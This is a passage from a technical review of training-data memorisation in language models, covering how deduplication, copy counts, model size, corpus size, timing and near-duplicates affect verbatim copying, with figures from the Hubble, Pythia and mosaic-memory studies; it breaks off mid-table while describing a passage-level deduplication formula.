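A close-to-chance result slightly understates the risk, because an attacker cares mostly about the few highest-scoring passages. Kandpal and colleagues therefore also set a strict threshold that wrongly flags only 0.1% of new text. At that threshold, the best score, which uses the second model, still caught 10% of single-copy passages, 100 times the rate of random guessing, and up to 60% of heavily repeated ones. About one in 1,000 of the 100-character stretches that the model wrote was a copy, so a million stretches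 would include about 1,000 copies and produce about 1,000 false alarms. If all the copies were of single-copy passages, the attacker would catch 100 of them, and about 9% of the flags would be right. If they were all of heavily repeated passages, up to about 38% of the flags would be right.

Kandpal and colleagues measured the twentyfold fall in copying on C4 by generating a million texts from each of two models, the original and the one trained without repeated passages. Here they counted longer runs, of 400 characters, to exclude passages too short for the 50-token deduplication to remove. The original model reproduced 1,427,212 distinct runs from its training data, and the deduplicated model reproduced 68,090.

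Deduplication made copied text harder to detect, but the effect depended on the score used. The AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 for the compression score and from 0.86 to 0.68 for the lower-case score, but only from 0.88 to 0.87 for the score that uses a second model. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that the few passages a model trained on deduplicated data still copies may be unusual and so easier to spot. On these numbers, deduplication protects training data mainly by making the model reproduce less of it, and an attacker with a good detector can still recognise much of what the model does reproduce.

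### Why natural copies leave the cause open

A passage with a thousand copies on the web is more likely than a passage with one copy to be a licence, a menu or a template, and such text is often simple and full of stock phrases. It probably also has many slightly altered copies that an exact count misses. Any of these differences could make it easier for a model to reproduce, so counts alone are not enough to isolate the effect of repetition.

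Doubling the number of epochs doubles how often a model sees each passage, yet it raised the amount of reproduced text only threefold, compared with roughly eightfold for doubling the copies. Some difference is expected because extra copies, unlike extra epochs, also increase a passage's share of the corpus. The rest may come from the kind of text that has many copies.

Counts of exact copies are least reliable for sequences that seem to have few copies. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) studied Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. In the 6.9-billion-parameter version, 94% of memorised sequences occurred at least once in every 5 million training examples. The researchers read the other 6% by hand and found that 54% were templates whose variable parts were usually in the prompt, 21% were variants of other texts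 with different spacing, punctuation or wording, 17% followed a pattern such as a number series, and 8% combined frequent patterns. These sequences either had more copies than exact matching could find or needed no memorising, since an earlier version of the model that had not yet been trained on them could already complete them.

Huang and colleagues then inserted new texts into Pythia's training data once each. The 6.9-billion-parameter model could repeat at most about 12 tokens of them, and fewer with larger training batches. Altered copies that exact matching misses could distort the curve from Kandpal and colleagues in either direction. They would flatten the curve if apparently unique passages have altered copies, and steepen it if passages with many exact copies have even more altered ones.

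### Random copies: the Hubble models

Wei and colleagues, at the University of Southern California and the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, avoided these problems by controlling the number of copies. They started with a filtered Common Crawl corpus that its builders had already deduplicated, then inserted passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies, chat logs and test questions. They randomly assigned each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies, with fewer texts at the higher levels. Smaller sets skipped some of these levels.

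The number of copies of each text was chosen at random, so the texts with 256 copies are on average as simple, as formulaic and as similar to the rest of the web as the texts with none. If a model does better on the texts with 256 copies, and the gap is too large for chance, the extra copies caused it. Texts with zero copies also show what a model can work out without having seen them. For instance, models that saw none of the biographies could often guess a nationality from a name. Models that saw some of the biographies assigned the unseen ones a higher probability than models that saw none, because they had learned the template. Comparing texts within the same model removes both effects.

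To keep the copy counts accurate, the researchers deleted 7,540 documents that matched an inserted text and dropped short test questions that already occurred in the corpus. They placed each insertion between two ordinary documents, as if the crawl had collected it. The insertions totalled 79.9 million tokens, 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one. To check that the different kinds of inserted text did not affect one another, they trained three more models with only one kind each, and the results matched.

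Assigning copy counts at random failed for one set of test questions, about sentences that leave words out. Many of these questions shared a first sentence but were assigned different copy counts. Models trained with the insertions therefore scored over 50% on questions they had supposedly never seen, while models trained without them scored almost zero. Wei and colleagues ruled out using this set to study the effect of corpus size. Random assignment supports causal conclusions only if texts in different groups are not near-duplicates of each other.

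In their main experiment, Wei and colleagues trained eight models, one for each combination of model size (1 or 8 billion parameters), corpus size (100 or 500 billion tokens), and whether the corpus included the inserted texts. The 100-billion-token corpus is the first part of the shuffled 500-billion-token corpus.

### Copies and model size

The clearest figures by copy count come from a test that used a model's prediction error on a text to detect whether the text was in its training data. The table shows the AUROC for the models trained on 500 billion tokens. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

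| Copies inserted | Biographies, 1B model | Biographies, 8B model | Little-read books, 1B model | Little-read books, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With one copy, detection is barely better than guessing, as Kandpal and colleagues found for natural text, and with 256 copies it is practically perfect. In between, the larger model needs fewer copies than the smaller one to reach the same score. With 16 copies of a biography, the detection score is 0.90 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.70 for the 1-billion-parameter model. How many copies make a text risky also depends on the text, since the book passages needed more copies than the biographies.

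The effect of duplication can be detected at fewer copies than a model needs to reproduce a passage. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably lowered the model's error on it, but it did not begin to reproduce such passages word for word until there were 16 copies.

The effect of model size agrees with earlier work on natural copies. Carlini and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in size among the GPT-Neo models raised the share of extractable sequences by 19 percentage points, in a sample that deliberately over-represented repeated text. Depth had a smaller effect in Hubble, where Wei and colleagues found that deeper models with about the same number of parameters memorised slightly more.

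### Corpus size

The 8-billion-parameter models trained on 100 and 500 billion tokens had the same texts inserted into their training data, with the same number of copies of each. On nearly every test, memorisation rose more slowly with the number of copies in the model trained on the larger corpus, an effect Wei and colleagues call dilution. A text with 256 copies appears about once every 390 million tokens in the smaller corpus and once every 2 billion in the larger one.

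The researchers conclude that the risk depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the corpus. The experiment supports the direction of that claim but does not establish the exact relationship. The copy counts increase by factors of four and the corpus sizes differ by a factor of five, so no two groups have exactly the same relative frequency. The experiment therefore does not show whether 80 copies in 500 billion tokens have the same effect as 16 in 100 billion.

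Dilution also makes a model less likely to memorise a particular text, but it may not reduce the total amount the model memorises. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) compares several families of open models and finds that the number of memorised sequences grows with corpus size, up to 6 trillion tokens. The families differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the Hubble comparison. Still, a larger crawl contains more texts that a model could memorise, and it may well include more copies of the existing ones, whereas Hubble holds the copy counts fixed.

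### Timing

Wei and colleagues also tested whether it matters when a model sees the copies. They trained six more 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, inserting the texts during only one half or one quarter of training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model showed no memorisation of them. When they came in the last quarter, it memorised more than a model that saw the same copies spread evenly over training.

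Checkpoints, copies of the model saved every 2,000 steps, show how this happened. Memorisation of texts with 256 copies rose during the insertions, peaked when they ended, and then decayed. Late insertion may also increase memorisation because a better-trained model learns a new text faster. When Huang and colleagues inserted the same new texts into Pythia's training after 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 steps, later insertion led to longer memorised stretches.

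*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) traces sampled sequences through the training of a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters and shows that much of the memorisation happens early. This seems to conflict with the previous finding, but the two are compatible if the Pythia sequences kept recurring, which is likely for naturally repeated text. A model could then learn them early and retain them through repetition.

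Wei and colleagues recommend placing sensitive data early in training, but a developer who knows which data are sensitive could usually delete them. The approach also works only if the text doesn't appear again later in training, and some developers, including Beam's, repeat parts of their corpus. The experiments on timing covered only the smallest model and corpus, so larger models may forget less.

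### Biographies

The biographies show how copying could affect a real person. Most were synthetic, built from a template that gave each invented person a nationality, birthplace, university, date of birth, email address, occupation and a long random identifier. The researchers asked the models for one missing detail and varied how much of the rest they provided. In some tests the model chose from 10 candidate answers (15 for email addresses), and in others it wrote the answer itself.

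When the prompt contained most of the other details, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens produced the missing one almost 100% of the time after only 16 copies. When the prompt contained only the name, accuracy was much lower. The near-perfect figure therefore applies to an attacker who already has most of a person's record. Results were similar for real people's biographies from European Court of Human Rights records when the prompt contained the preceding text.

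Some details leaked more easily than others. Models could often reproduce email addresses even from short prompts. They could produce the random identifier when given the whole preceding biography, but when given only the name they tended to answer with a general statement instead. Occupations were hard to infer from a short prompt even with many copies. Wei and colleagues treat all these rates as lower bounds, since a better prompt might extract more from the same model. Models also learned facts from differently worded versions of a biography, which matters for any method that removes only exact copies.

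### What deduplication changes

Of these causes, deduplication changes only the number of copies, not the model's size or the timing. How much it helps depends on how many copies a text starts with. Going by the table, cutting a biography from 256 copies to one would take detection in the larger model from perfect to nearly random, while cutting it from four copies to one would lower detection only from 0.65 to 0.54.

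The C4 retest found no such benefit for the most frequent passages, probably because altered copies had survived, whereas the Hubble figures describe texts that really do appear only once. If a deduplication program leaves 20 copies of a passage, a model is only slightly less likely to reproduce it, and 20 copies may be enough for a large model to do so.

Removing duplicates also shrinks the corpus, so each remaining copy makes up a larger share of it. Near-duplicate removal more than halved the part of Beam's data with reported figures, so a page with one copy before and after makes up 2.1 times as large a share. This probably matters little for such a page, because its risk of being reproduced is already very low, but it could matter for a text that keeps several copies. Training for more epochs on the smaller corpus shows the model each text more times, which undoes part of the benefit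 of deduplication.

In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of a test question was enough to raise accuracy on three of the standard tests that Wei and colleagues inserted into the training data.

### What predicts memorisation apart from copies

Texts with the same number of copies can differ greatly in how easily a model memorises them. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) tried to predict which texts a model would memorise during fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a smaller data set. They fine-tuned three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters for one epoch on a million sequences from each of six sources: web pages, books, mathematics, source code, chat logs and emails. They tested memorisation as Carlini and colleagues did, with 50-token prompts, and left out sequences the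 model could complete before fine-tuning.

Their predictor is a small classifier that learns from the outcome of one fine-tuning run. It uses only measurements on the model before fine-tuning, and they fall into three kinds:

- how far the text compresses;
- how well the model already predicts it, and how evenly across its tokens;
- how strongly the model reacts to it, including how far its error falls after a single training step on that text.

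To look for predictors of memorisation other than repetition, Borkar and colleagues removed duplicates and near-duplicates from the classifier's data. For Pythia, the AUROC then ranged from 0.90 for chat logs to 0.999 for books. Compressibility alone reached only 0.60 to 0.78. The other two kinds of measurement did far better, so the best predictor of whether a model will memorise a text is how easily the model learns it.

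Only the classifier's examples were deduplicated, however. The fine-tuning data still contained duplicates, so a test sequence may have appeared in it several times. The study shows which signs remain useful for predicting memorisation without copy counts, but not how much a model would memorise from a fully deduplicated set.

When the researchers put the duplicates back and gave the classifier the copy counts, the importance of repetition varied by source. For chat logs, the classifier scored 0.96 with Pythia when it used copy counts and compressibility, and 0.79 when it used how well the model already predicted the text. For web pages, the scores were 0.68 and 0.98. Pythia memorised 4.1% of the chat sequences and 0.015% of the web sequences, so copies mattered most where memorisation was common.

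Repetition also partly explained why some texts seemed easy for Pythia to predict. Borkar and colleagues counted how often eight-token fragments of each text occurred in the Pile, Pythia's training corpus. Texts that the model already predicted very well had by far the most overlap. In source code, these texts had a median of 97,500 matches, compared with 114 for the texts the model learned most slowly.

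They then compared memorised texts with others that were equally easy for the model to learn, this time counting matches for each text's fragments in the fine-tuning data. The memorised texts generally had far more matches. Among mathematics texts that the model learned quickly, the median was 4,700 matches for memorised texts and 35 for the others. Emails did not follow this pattern with eight-token fragments, probably because headers and disclaimers recur in almost all of them, but they did with 32-token fragments. A text can therefore be unique as a whole and still consist largely of pieces that appear many times in the training data, and document-level deduplication does not remove those pieces.

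Borkar and colleagues also used the forecast as a filter, removing the 10% of sequences with the highest predicted risk and fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model again. The share of memorised sequences fell from 3.72% to 1.87% for source code, from 4.87% to 2.90% for chat logs, and to zero for web pages and books. Removing a random 10% instead changed each rate by at most 7% of its value. The filter did little harm to the model's predictions, as perplexity on new text from the same source rose by at most 1.6%. It has not yet had a comparable test in pretraining, where obtaining the labels that one fine-tuning run provides would take much more compute.

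## The Pythia models: deduplication with only a small fall in memorisation

Pythia is a set of 16 open language models that the research group EleutherAI released in 2023. The developers trained eight models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the Pile, a curated collection of English text, and the same eight sizes on a deduplicated copy. Both versions are public, so other researchers can test the effect of deduplication. They have found much less benefit than the tenfold fall in copying that Lee and colleagues measured on C4. The deduplicated models copy slightly less than the standard ones by some measures and slightly more by others.

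### How the two versions differ

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, removed duplicates from the Pile using MinHash with banding and a similarity threshold of 0.87, compared with 0.8 for C4. Changing seven scattered words in a 500-word page brings its similarity to the original below 0.87 when the pages are compared by their five-word runs. Like near-duplicate removal on C4, the program compared only whole documents.

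Deduplication cut the Pile from 334 billion tokens to 207 billion, a reduction of 38%. (Some papers put the Pile at 300 billion, which is the length of the training runs.) On C4, the two methods removed 2% and 7% of the tokens. The Pile's creators had deliberately included some sources more than once to give them more weight, which explains part of its repetition.

Every Pythia model trained on about 300 billion tokens. The standard models therefore trained on about 90% of the Pile. The deduplicated models reached the end of their smaller corpus after about 98,700 of the 143,000 training steps and started again, completing about 1.45 epochs. According to *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024), the second pass used the same documents, but not necessarily cut into the same training sequences.

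Biderman and colleagues found no sign that the second pass harmed the models' scores on standard tests, and no clear gain in performance from deduplication. They suggest that the Pile's deliberate repeats may not behave like ordinary duplicates, or that deduplication helped elsewhere because the other corpora were of lower quality.

### Sequences the models can complete

Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) were the first to measure memorisation in the pair, in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of a training sequence and had it continue with the most likely token at each step. They counted the sequence as memorised if the next 32 tokens all matched the original. They tested only the first 64 tokens of each 2,048-token sequence, because running all the training data through a model once would have taken about a third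 as much computation as training it.

The standard 12-billion-parameter model had memorised 1.62% of its training sequences, or about 2.4 million out of 146 million. The deduplicated models memorised less, "albeit slightly". The researchers suggested that the extra half epoch of training might have offset the benefit of deduplication, but they did not test this.

The fall was small even though the measure should favour the deduplicated models, because each percentage refers to the model's own training data. Suppose a standard model and a deduplicated model have both memorised a software licence that opens 1,000 sequences in the standard corpus and one in the deduplicated corpus. The licence then adds 1,000 memorised sequences to the standard model's count and one to the deduplicated model's, although both can recite it equally well.

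The test is also strict, since one wrong token among the 32 fails it. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* re-ran it on Pythia models of several sizes and could not confirm 10 to 20% of the sequences it sampled from the published list of memorised ones, probably because of small numerical differences between machines. Such errors don't necessarily favour either version, but they make a slight difference between the two harder to trust.

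### Text the models write

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, measured copying in the models' output. They prompted each model with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia, collected a billion tokens and searched them for runs of 50 tokens that occur word for word in training text. They also estimated how many different runs they would find if the models generated more text.

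| Model | Output that copies training text | Different 50-token runs found | Estimated total of different runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, standard | 0.453% | 811,384 | 4,366,732 |
| 1.4B, deduplicated | 0.578% | 837,582 | 4,147,688 |
| 6.9B, standard | 0.548% | 1,281,172 | 6,762,021 |
| 6.9B, deduplicated | 0.596% | 1,313,758 | 6,761,831 |

Nasr and colleagues conclude that deduplication slightly reduced the total amount of extractable text and increased the rate at which the models emit it. The evidence is stronger for the higher rate, which rose by 28% in the smaller model and 9% in the larger one. The number of different runs of copied text rose by only about 3%, so the deduplicated models mostly repeated the same text more often.

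The fall in the total depends on the estimates in the last column. The estimate fell by 5% for the smaller model and by a negligible 190 runs out of 6.8 million for the larger one. The Good–Turing method behind these estimates uses the frequencies of the runs found so far to predict how often the next one will be new, and it gives figures that are much too low when there is too little data. For a different model, GPT-Neo with 6 billion parameters, the estimate from a billion tokens was about 3.6 million runs, but generating 500 times as much text produced more than 30 million. A 5% difference between two such estimates is weak evidence of a fall.

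The share of copied output fell with deduplication in the C4 models but rose in the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia pair, although the models are close in size and the 50-token rule is the same. The standard Pythia model copied less than a quarter as much as the original C4 model, which left less for deduplication to remove. The prompts and corpora also differed, so the two sets of rates are only roughly comparable.

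### New tests of the pair in 2026

More recent studies agree that the difference is small. In *Leak It*, Maricato (2026) used 500 documents from the Pile, 300 with an email address and 200 with a telephone number. He gave the model the text just before the address or number, drew 32 continuations and checked whether any contained that exact address or number. As a control, he repeated the test using the beginning of an unrelated document as the prompt. He excluded any address or number that the model also produced in the control, since the model might produce a very common one after any text.

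By this rule the standard model with 2.8 billion parameters leaked 12.8% of the addresses and numbers, and its deduplicated twin leaked 14.0%. Before the control, both models reproduced the same 77 addresses and numbers, the standard model reproduced another 9, and the deduplicated model another 13. This difference could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.52). Maricato warns that the test would not detect a reduction of a few percentage points. It would almost certainly have detected a tenfold fall, which would have cut the standard model's 86 reproductions to about 9. Model size mattered much more than deduplication. Among the standard models, the leak rate rose from 5.6% at 410 million parameters to 16.6% at 6.9 billion.

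*AttenMIA* (2026) tests membership inference, where an attacker tries to tell whether a given text was in the training data without making the model reproduce it. The attack looks for signs in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. It worked only slightly less well on the deduplicated Pythia models, which the paper attributes to coarse deduplication. But we shouldn't expect deduplication to hide a text that had only one copy to start with, and the deduplicated models were trained on such texts more often than the standard models were.

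A third test measured repetitive output rather than memorisation. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, started the 410-million-parameter models from 96 random pairs of tokens and repeatedly added the most likely next token given the last two. The standard model ended up repeating a single token forever from 44 of the starting points, and the deduplicated model from 41. Vera Zúñiga does not treat the comparison as a clean test of deduplication, because the second pass through the deduplicated data brings back some of the repetition that deduplication removed.

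### How often each model read a text

The effect of the extra half epoch depends on how many copies of a text were in the original data. The deduplicated models trained on a text with one copy about 1.5 times on average, while the standard models trained on it about once. For a text with 100 copies, the averages were about 1.5 and 100, provided the program found all the duplicates. The table gives more exact averages, which account for the standard models' unfinished pass, and includes a case in which the program missed a tenth of the copies.

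| Copies in the Pile | Standard model | Deduplicated, one copy left | Deduplicated, 10% of copies left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.45 | – |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.45 | – |
| 10 | 9 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| 100 | 90 | 1.45 | 14.5 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 1.45 | 145 |

The deduplicated models trained on a text more often than the standard models did if more than 62% of its copies survived (207 billion divided by 334 billion), and less often if a smaller share did. They trained about 1.6 times as often on text that was unique from the start.

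The effect may also be small because most of the removed text came from passages with only two or three copies. In the table, readings of such passages fell only from 1.8 or 2.7 to 1.45. Passages with so few copies are rarely memorised anyway, so removing the extra copies would shrink the corpus a lot but reduce memorisation very little, even without extra passes or missed copies. The Pile's deliberate repeats make this plausible, but none of these studies measured it.

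### Extra passes or missed copies

Some evidence suggests that extra passes over the data increase memorisation. Nasr and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained on parts of C4 for different numbers of epochs, and could extract more from those trained for more epochs. Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the epochs roughly tripled copying. If that relation also holds for fractions of an epoch, going from 0.9 to 1.45 passes would roughly double copying. A tenfold fall would then shrink to a fivefold one, which is still large.

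The C4 results also suggest that extra passes over the data are not enough to explain the small fall in memorisation. After two epochs, the deduplicated C4 models still copied 7 and 11 times less than the original model did after one, so they kept most of the benefit of deduplication.

In their memorisation study, Biderman and colleagues also compared which of the first 23 million training sequences each 12-billion-parameter model had memorised at several points in training with which it had memorised by the end. The table gives the share of the final memorised set that each model had already memorised by each point.

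| Sequences read so far | Standard 12B | Deduplicated 12B |
|---|---|---|
| 23 million | 50.0% | 52.3% |
| 65 million | 64.1% | 65.8% |
| 85 million | 71.1% | 72.4% |
| 105 million | 80.9% | 82.0% |
| 126 million | 91.6% | 92.0% |

The deduplicated model began its second pass through the data after about 101 million sequences. If that pass had caused a burst of memorisation, the share of its finally memorised sequences that it had already memorised by then would have been smaller than the standard model's share at the same point. It was slightly larger, and the two models followed almost the same course afterwards. This evidence is indirect, because the figures are shares rather than totals and because the standard model was still being trained on new copies of earlier text during the same period.

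There is more direct evidence that deduplication missed some copies. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) used the same 32-token test to study what the deduplicated models had memorised. At every model size, most of the memorised sequences had a continuation that occurred at least six times in the corpus. The researchers appear to have counted copies in the deduplicated text, in which case the program had left these copies in. Sequences that had fewer copies and followed no simple pattern, such as counting, made up 4.5% of the memorised set in the smallest model and 11.3% in the largest.

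The repeated prose was mostly web boilerplate, religious texts, software licences and other legal wording, and the repeated code was mostly standard web-page markup and scripts. Such text often sits inside documents that are otherwise different, so comparing whole documents misses it. Nasr and colleagues also blame coarse deduplication, but they did not test this by training a model on more thoroughly cleaned data. The study by Prashanth and colleagues also does not show how far memorisation would have fallen if the remaining copies had been removed.

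The public checkpoints, saved every 1,000 steps, would allow a cleaner test. At step 98,000 the deduplicated models had not yet finished their first pass, and the standard models had read the same number of tokens. If extra passes hid the benefit of deduplication, the deduplicated model should memorise far less than the standard one at that step, and the gap should narrow by the end of training. If memorisation fell only slightly because deduplication missed some copies, the gap should already be small. Comparing the two versions at the same step also controls for the learning rate, which sets the size of each update and changes during training. Lesci and colleagues found that it strongly affects how well a model memorises a text.

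Both models would have to complete the same texts, sorted by their copy counts before and after deduplication. Otherwise the standard model's score would again count the same licence a thousand times. Biderman and colleagues, in the paper that introduced Pythia, suggest comparing checkpoints from just before and after the end of the first epoch, which would show the effect of the second epoch but not of deduplication. *MoPe* (2023) used a deduplicated checkpoint from the end of the first epoch for a privacy attack, so the checkpoints are usable for this purpose, but it did not compare them with the standard models.

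## Near-duplicates that survive deduplication

Memorisation fell only slightly in the Pythia models, probably because deduplication left repeated text in the Pile. Some of that text differs from copy to copy. The effect of these altered copies depends on how many remain and how much each one adds to a model's memory of the original. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, found that a copy with 5 of its 100 tokens changed adds about 0.8 times as much as an exact copy.

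### Why a quoted paragraph survives

Suppose ten pages of 500 tokens each quote the same 100-token paragraph and otherwise have nothing in common. Each page has 496 five-token runs, and any two pages share the 96 that lie inside the paragraph. Their Jaccard similarity is 96 / (496 + 496 − 96), or 0.11, far below the usual thresholds of 0.7 or 0.8. To reach 0.8, two pages of this length would have to share an unbroken stretch of 445 tokens. Deduplication with FineWeb's banding settings would flag a pair with a similarity of 0.11 about once in four million tries. It would therefore keep all ten pages, leaving ten copies of the paragraph in the corpus.

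If only one page quotes the paragraph exactly and the other nine each change one token in every 20, the similarity between the exact page and an altered one falls to 0.08. The longest stretch they share is 19 tokens, so a suffix-array search for repeats of 50 tokens misses the altered copies too.

*DataComp-LM* (2024), a study of ways to build training sets, treats pages that combine a good deal of unique text with heavily repeated boilerplate as a separate kind of duplicate, one that requires comparison within documents. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) notes that a page may also consist of sections copied from many different pages, so that it resembles none of them closely enough to be flagged as a duplicate. Lowering the threshold is a poor remedy, since deleting pages at a similarity of 0.1 would throw away 400 unique tokens to remove 100 repeated ones.

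### What an altered copy is worth

Shilov and colleagues used Meta's language model Llama 2 to write 200 sequences of 100 tokens, and inserted a random half of them into 100 public-domain books with 8.8 million tokens in total. Each inserted sequence appeared ten times in one book, once in its original form and nine times with R randomly chosen tokens replaced. The replacements came from another model's ten most likely words for the position, so the altered text still read fairly naturally. They then trained an existing model on the books for one epoch and measured how well its prediction error separated the inserted sequences from the half left out.

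To express the result as a number of exact copies, they repeated the training with between one and ten exact copies and found the number that gave the same AUROC. In one run with ten changed tokens, the original and its nine altered copies together had the same effect as 6.36 exact copies. Subtracting the original leaves 5.36 for the nine altered copies, or 0.60 each. The average over five runs was 0.65 per altered copy. The table gives the averages for GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters.

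| Tokens changed, out of 100 | AUROC | Effect of one altered copy (exact copy = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0 |

The often-quoted figure of 0.8 applies to five changes with plausible replacement words. With random replacement words, it drops to 0.73. Results were similar for three other small models (Gemma, Phi-2 and Llama 3.2) and for different learning rates and detection methods.

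In the ten-page example, nine altered copies at 0.8 each plus the exact one would have the effect of about eight exact copies. But the experiment always included one exact copy, so it does not show what happens when every copy is altered. It also placed ten copies in 8.8 million tokens, far more densely than Hubble's insertions, and continued training finished models instead of starting from scratch. The relative effect of an altered copy may generalise better than the absolute amount of memorisation, though Shilov and colleagues tested nothing near the scale of a real training run.

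Altered copies also make a model more likely to reproduce the original, but this effect seems to fade faster than the effect on AUROC as more tokens are changed. The researchers prompted GPT-Neo with the first 50 tokens of each sequence and scored the overlap between its continuation and the true one from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.06 after one exact copy and 0.18 after ten. With nine altered copies, it was 0.13 when five tokens were changed in each and 0.11 when ten were. Changing ten tokens per copy therefore removed more than half of the gain in reproduction but only about an eighth of the gain in AUROC. Shilov and colleagues interpret the results of the two tests as similar. They may be right, because the scores vary widely between sequences, but the 0.65 figure may not apply to copied output.

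### Assembling a passage from fragments

Altered copies of a sequence can still lead a model to memorise it because each copy is altered in different places. With ten random changes per copy, any given original token is intact in about eight of the nine altered versions. Most of the original's connections between tokens therefore recur often in training, even though no altered copy contains the whole sequence. Shilov and colleagues call this kind of memorisation mosaic memory.

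They also tested how much the effect depends on keeping the fragments together. Cutting each sequence into 20-token pieces and scattering them through the books gave an effect of 0.48. When the pieces stayed in order with one random token between them, the effect was 0.83, and with ten random tokens it was 0.70. Short intact stretches therefore account for much of the memorisation, but the model also links stretches across an interruption. The researchers suspect that attention learns to ignore the inserted tokens, but they did not test this. Changing the order weakened the effect more than inserting tokens did. When they shuffled pieces so that a tenth of all token pairs changed places, the effect fell to 0.53.

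Shared meaning contributed little. Paraphrases by three language models had effects of 0.13, 0.21 and 0.34, with larger effects for those that shared more four-token runs with the original. Even a copy with 15 of its 100 tokens replaced by random words, which garbles the sense, had more effect (0.43) than any of the paraphrases. The paraphrase figures suggest that semantic deduplication mostly removes text that adds little to word-for-word memorisation. Facts may behave differently, since the Hubble models learned personal details from reworded biographies. *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (Ntumba, 2026), an article from Imperial College London, where the researchers work, treats reworded text as almost equivalent to exact copies, which the paraphrase figures don't support.

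### How many near-duplicates remain

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye searched the Pile in the first version of *Mosaic Memory* (2024). They used a suffix array to find all 100-token sequences that occur at least twice, then sorted those with between 32 and 1,024 copies into 20 groups by copy count. They drew 100 sequences at random from each group, so the sample of 2,000 contains far more very common sequences than a random draw from the Pile would. They counted two sequences of the same length as near-duplicates if they differed in at most a set number of positions.

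Almost 15% of the sampled sequences had a near-duplicate that differed in a single token, and almost 30% had one that differed in four or fewer. For 10% of the sample, near-duplicates within four tokens outnumbered exact copies, so a sequence in this group with 32 exact copies occurs more than 64 times when near-duplicates are counted.

These counts are too low for several reasons. To save computation, the search compared each sequence only with sequences that occur at least twice, so it missed altered copies that appear only once, as many misquotations and filled-in templates do. The available version of the Pile lacked its copyrighted parts, about a fifth of the data. The search also compared tokens position by position, so it missed copies with a word added near the start, which shifts every later token.

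Altered copies on this scale could well distort studies that count only exact ones, such as that of Kandpal and colleagues. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that a near-duplicate of a training text should count as training data, and never as text the model has not seen. Borkar and colleagues counted both exact and altered copies. They found that copy counts combined with compressibility were the better predictor for Pythia on chat logs, and the same was true for the Llama and Qwen models on both chat logs and emails.

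For the 2026 version, Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token corpus whose builders had removed about half of the original data by comparing whole documents. More than 700,000 sequences of 100 tokens still occurred at least 1,000 times. The researchers took 100 sequences with about 1,000 copies each and scanned 5% of the corpus to estimate how many passages could be turned into each sequence with a limited number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions. On average, each sequence had about 4,000 near-duplicates within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. One source of near-duplicates was a long series of Wikipedia articles on French communes, which repeated the same text with a different name.

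In the researchers' insertion experiment with near-duplicates from SlimPajama, a near-duplicate had 0.71 of the effect of an exact copy at up to 10 edits and 0.32 at 41 to 50. If these shares hold for thousands of copies, which is a large extrapolation, the 4,000 closest near-duplicates have more effect than the 1,000 exact copies. Removing every 50-token match with the target sequence would still leave about 2,500 near-duplicates within 20 edits. The sample consists of highly repeated text, and the researchers do not expect a random sequence to have many altered copies.

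### Removing passages instead of documents

To remove a quoted paragraph without deleting the whole page, a program has to compare units smaller than whole documents. Wang and colleagues at Tencent measured how many repeated lines remained after MinHash had deduplicated whole documents. Lines that occurred only once made up 54% of the remaining text, lines with two to four copies made up 22%, and lines with more than 20 copies made up 11%.

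Instead of running suffix arrays on separate parts of the corpus, Wang and colleagues count copies across the whole of it:

1. The program splits each document at paragraph breaks, line breaks and sentence ends, and joins any piece shorter than 32 characters to the text that follows. Blocks of code stay whole.
2. In prose, it replaces every number with a placeholder, so that notices differing only in a date or price match.
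3. It hashes each piece and adds up the number of copies, C, over the entire corpus.
4. From C and the length of the piece in characters, L, it works out how many copies to keep.
5. It keeps that many and marks the rest, but deletes marked text only where at least 100 characters of it stand together. This avoids leaving a page full of small holes.

The number to keep is

g = C × 0.97^(C − 1)

copies kept = 1 + (g − 1) × (1 − L/512), rounded up

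For pieces of 512 characters or more, it is always one. The formula for g gives the average number of copies that would escape detection in a corpus divided into about 33 parts. Wang and colleagues liked the curve this produces, which spares rare repeats and cuts common ones hard, and made it an explicit rule. It works out as follows:

| Copies in the corpus | Kept, 100 characters | Kept, 400 characters | Kept, 512 or more |
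|---|---|---|---|
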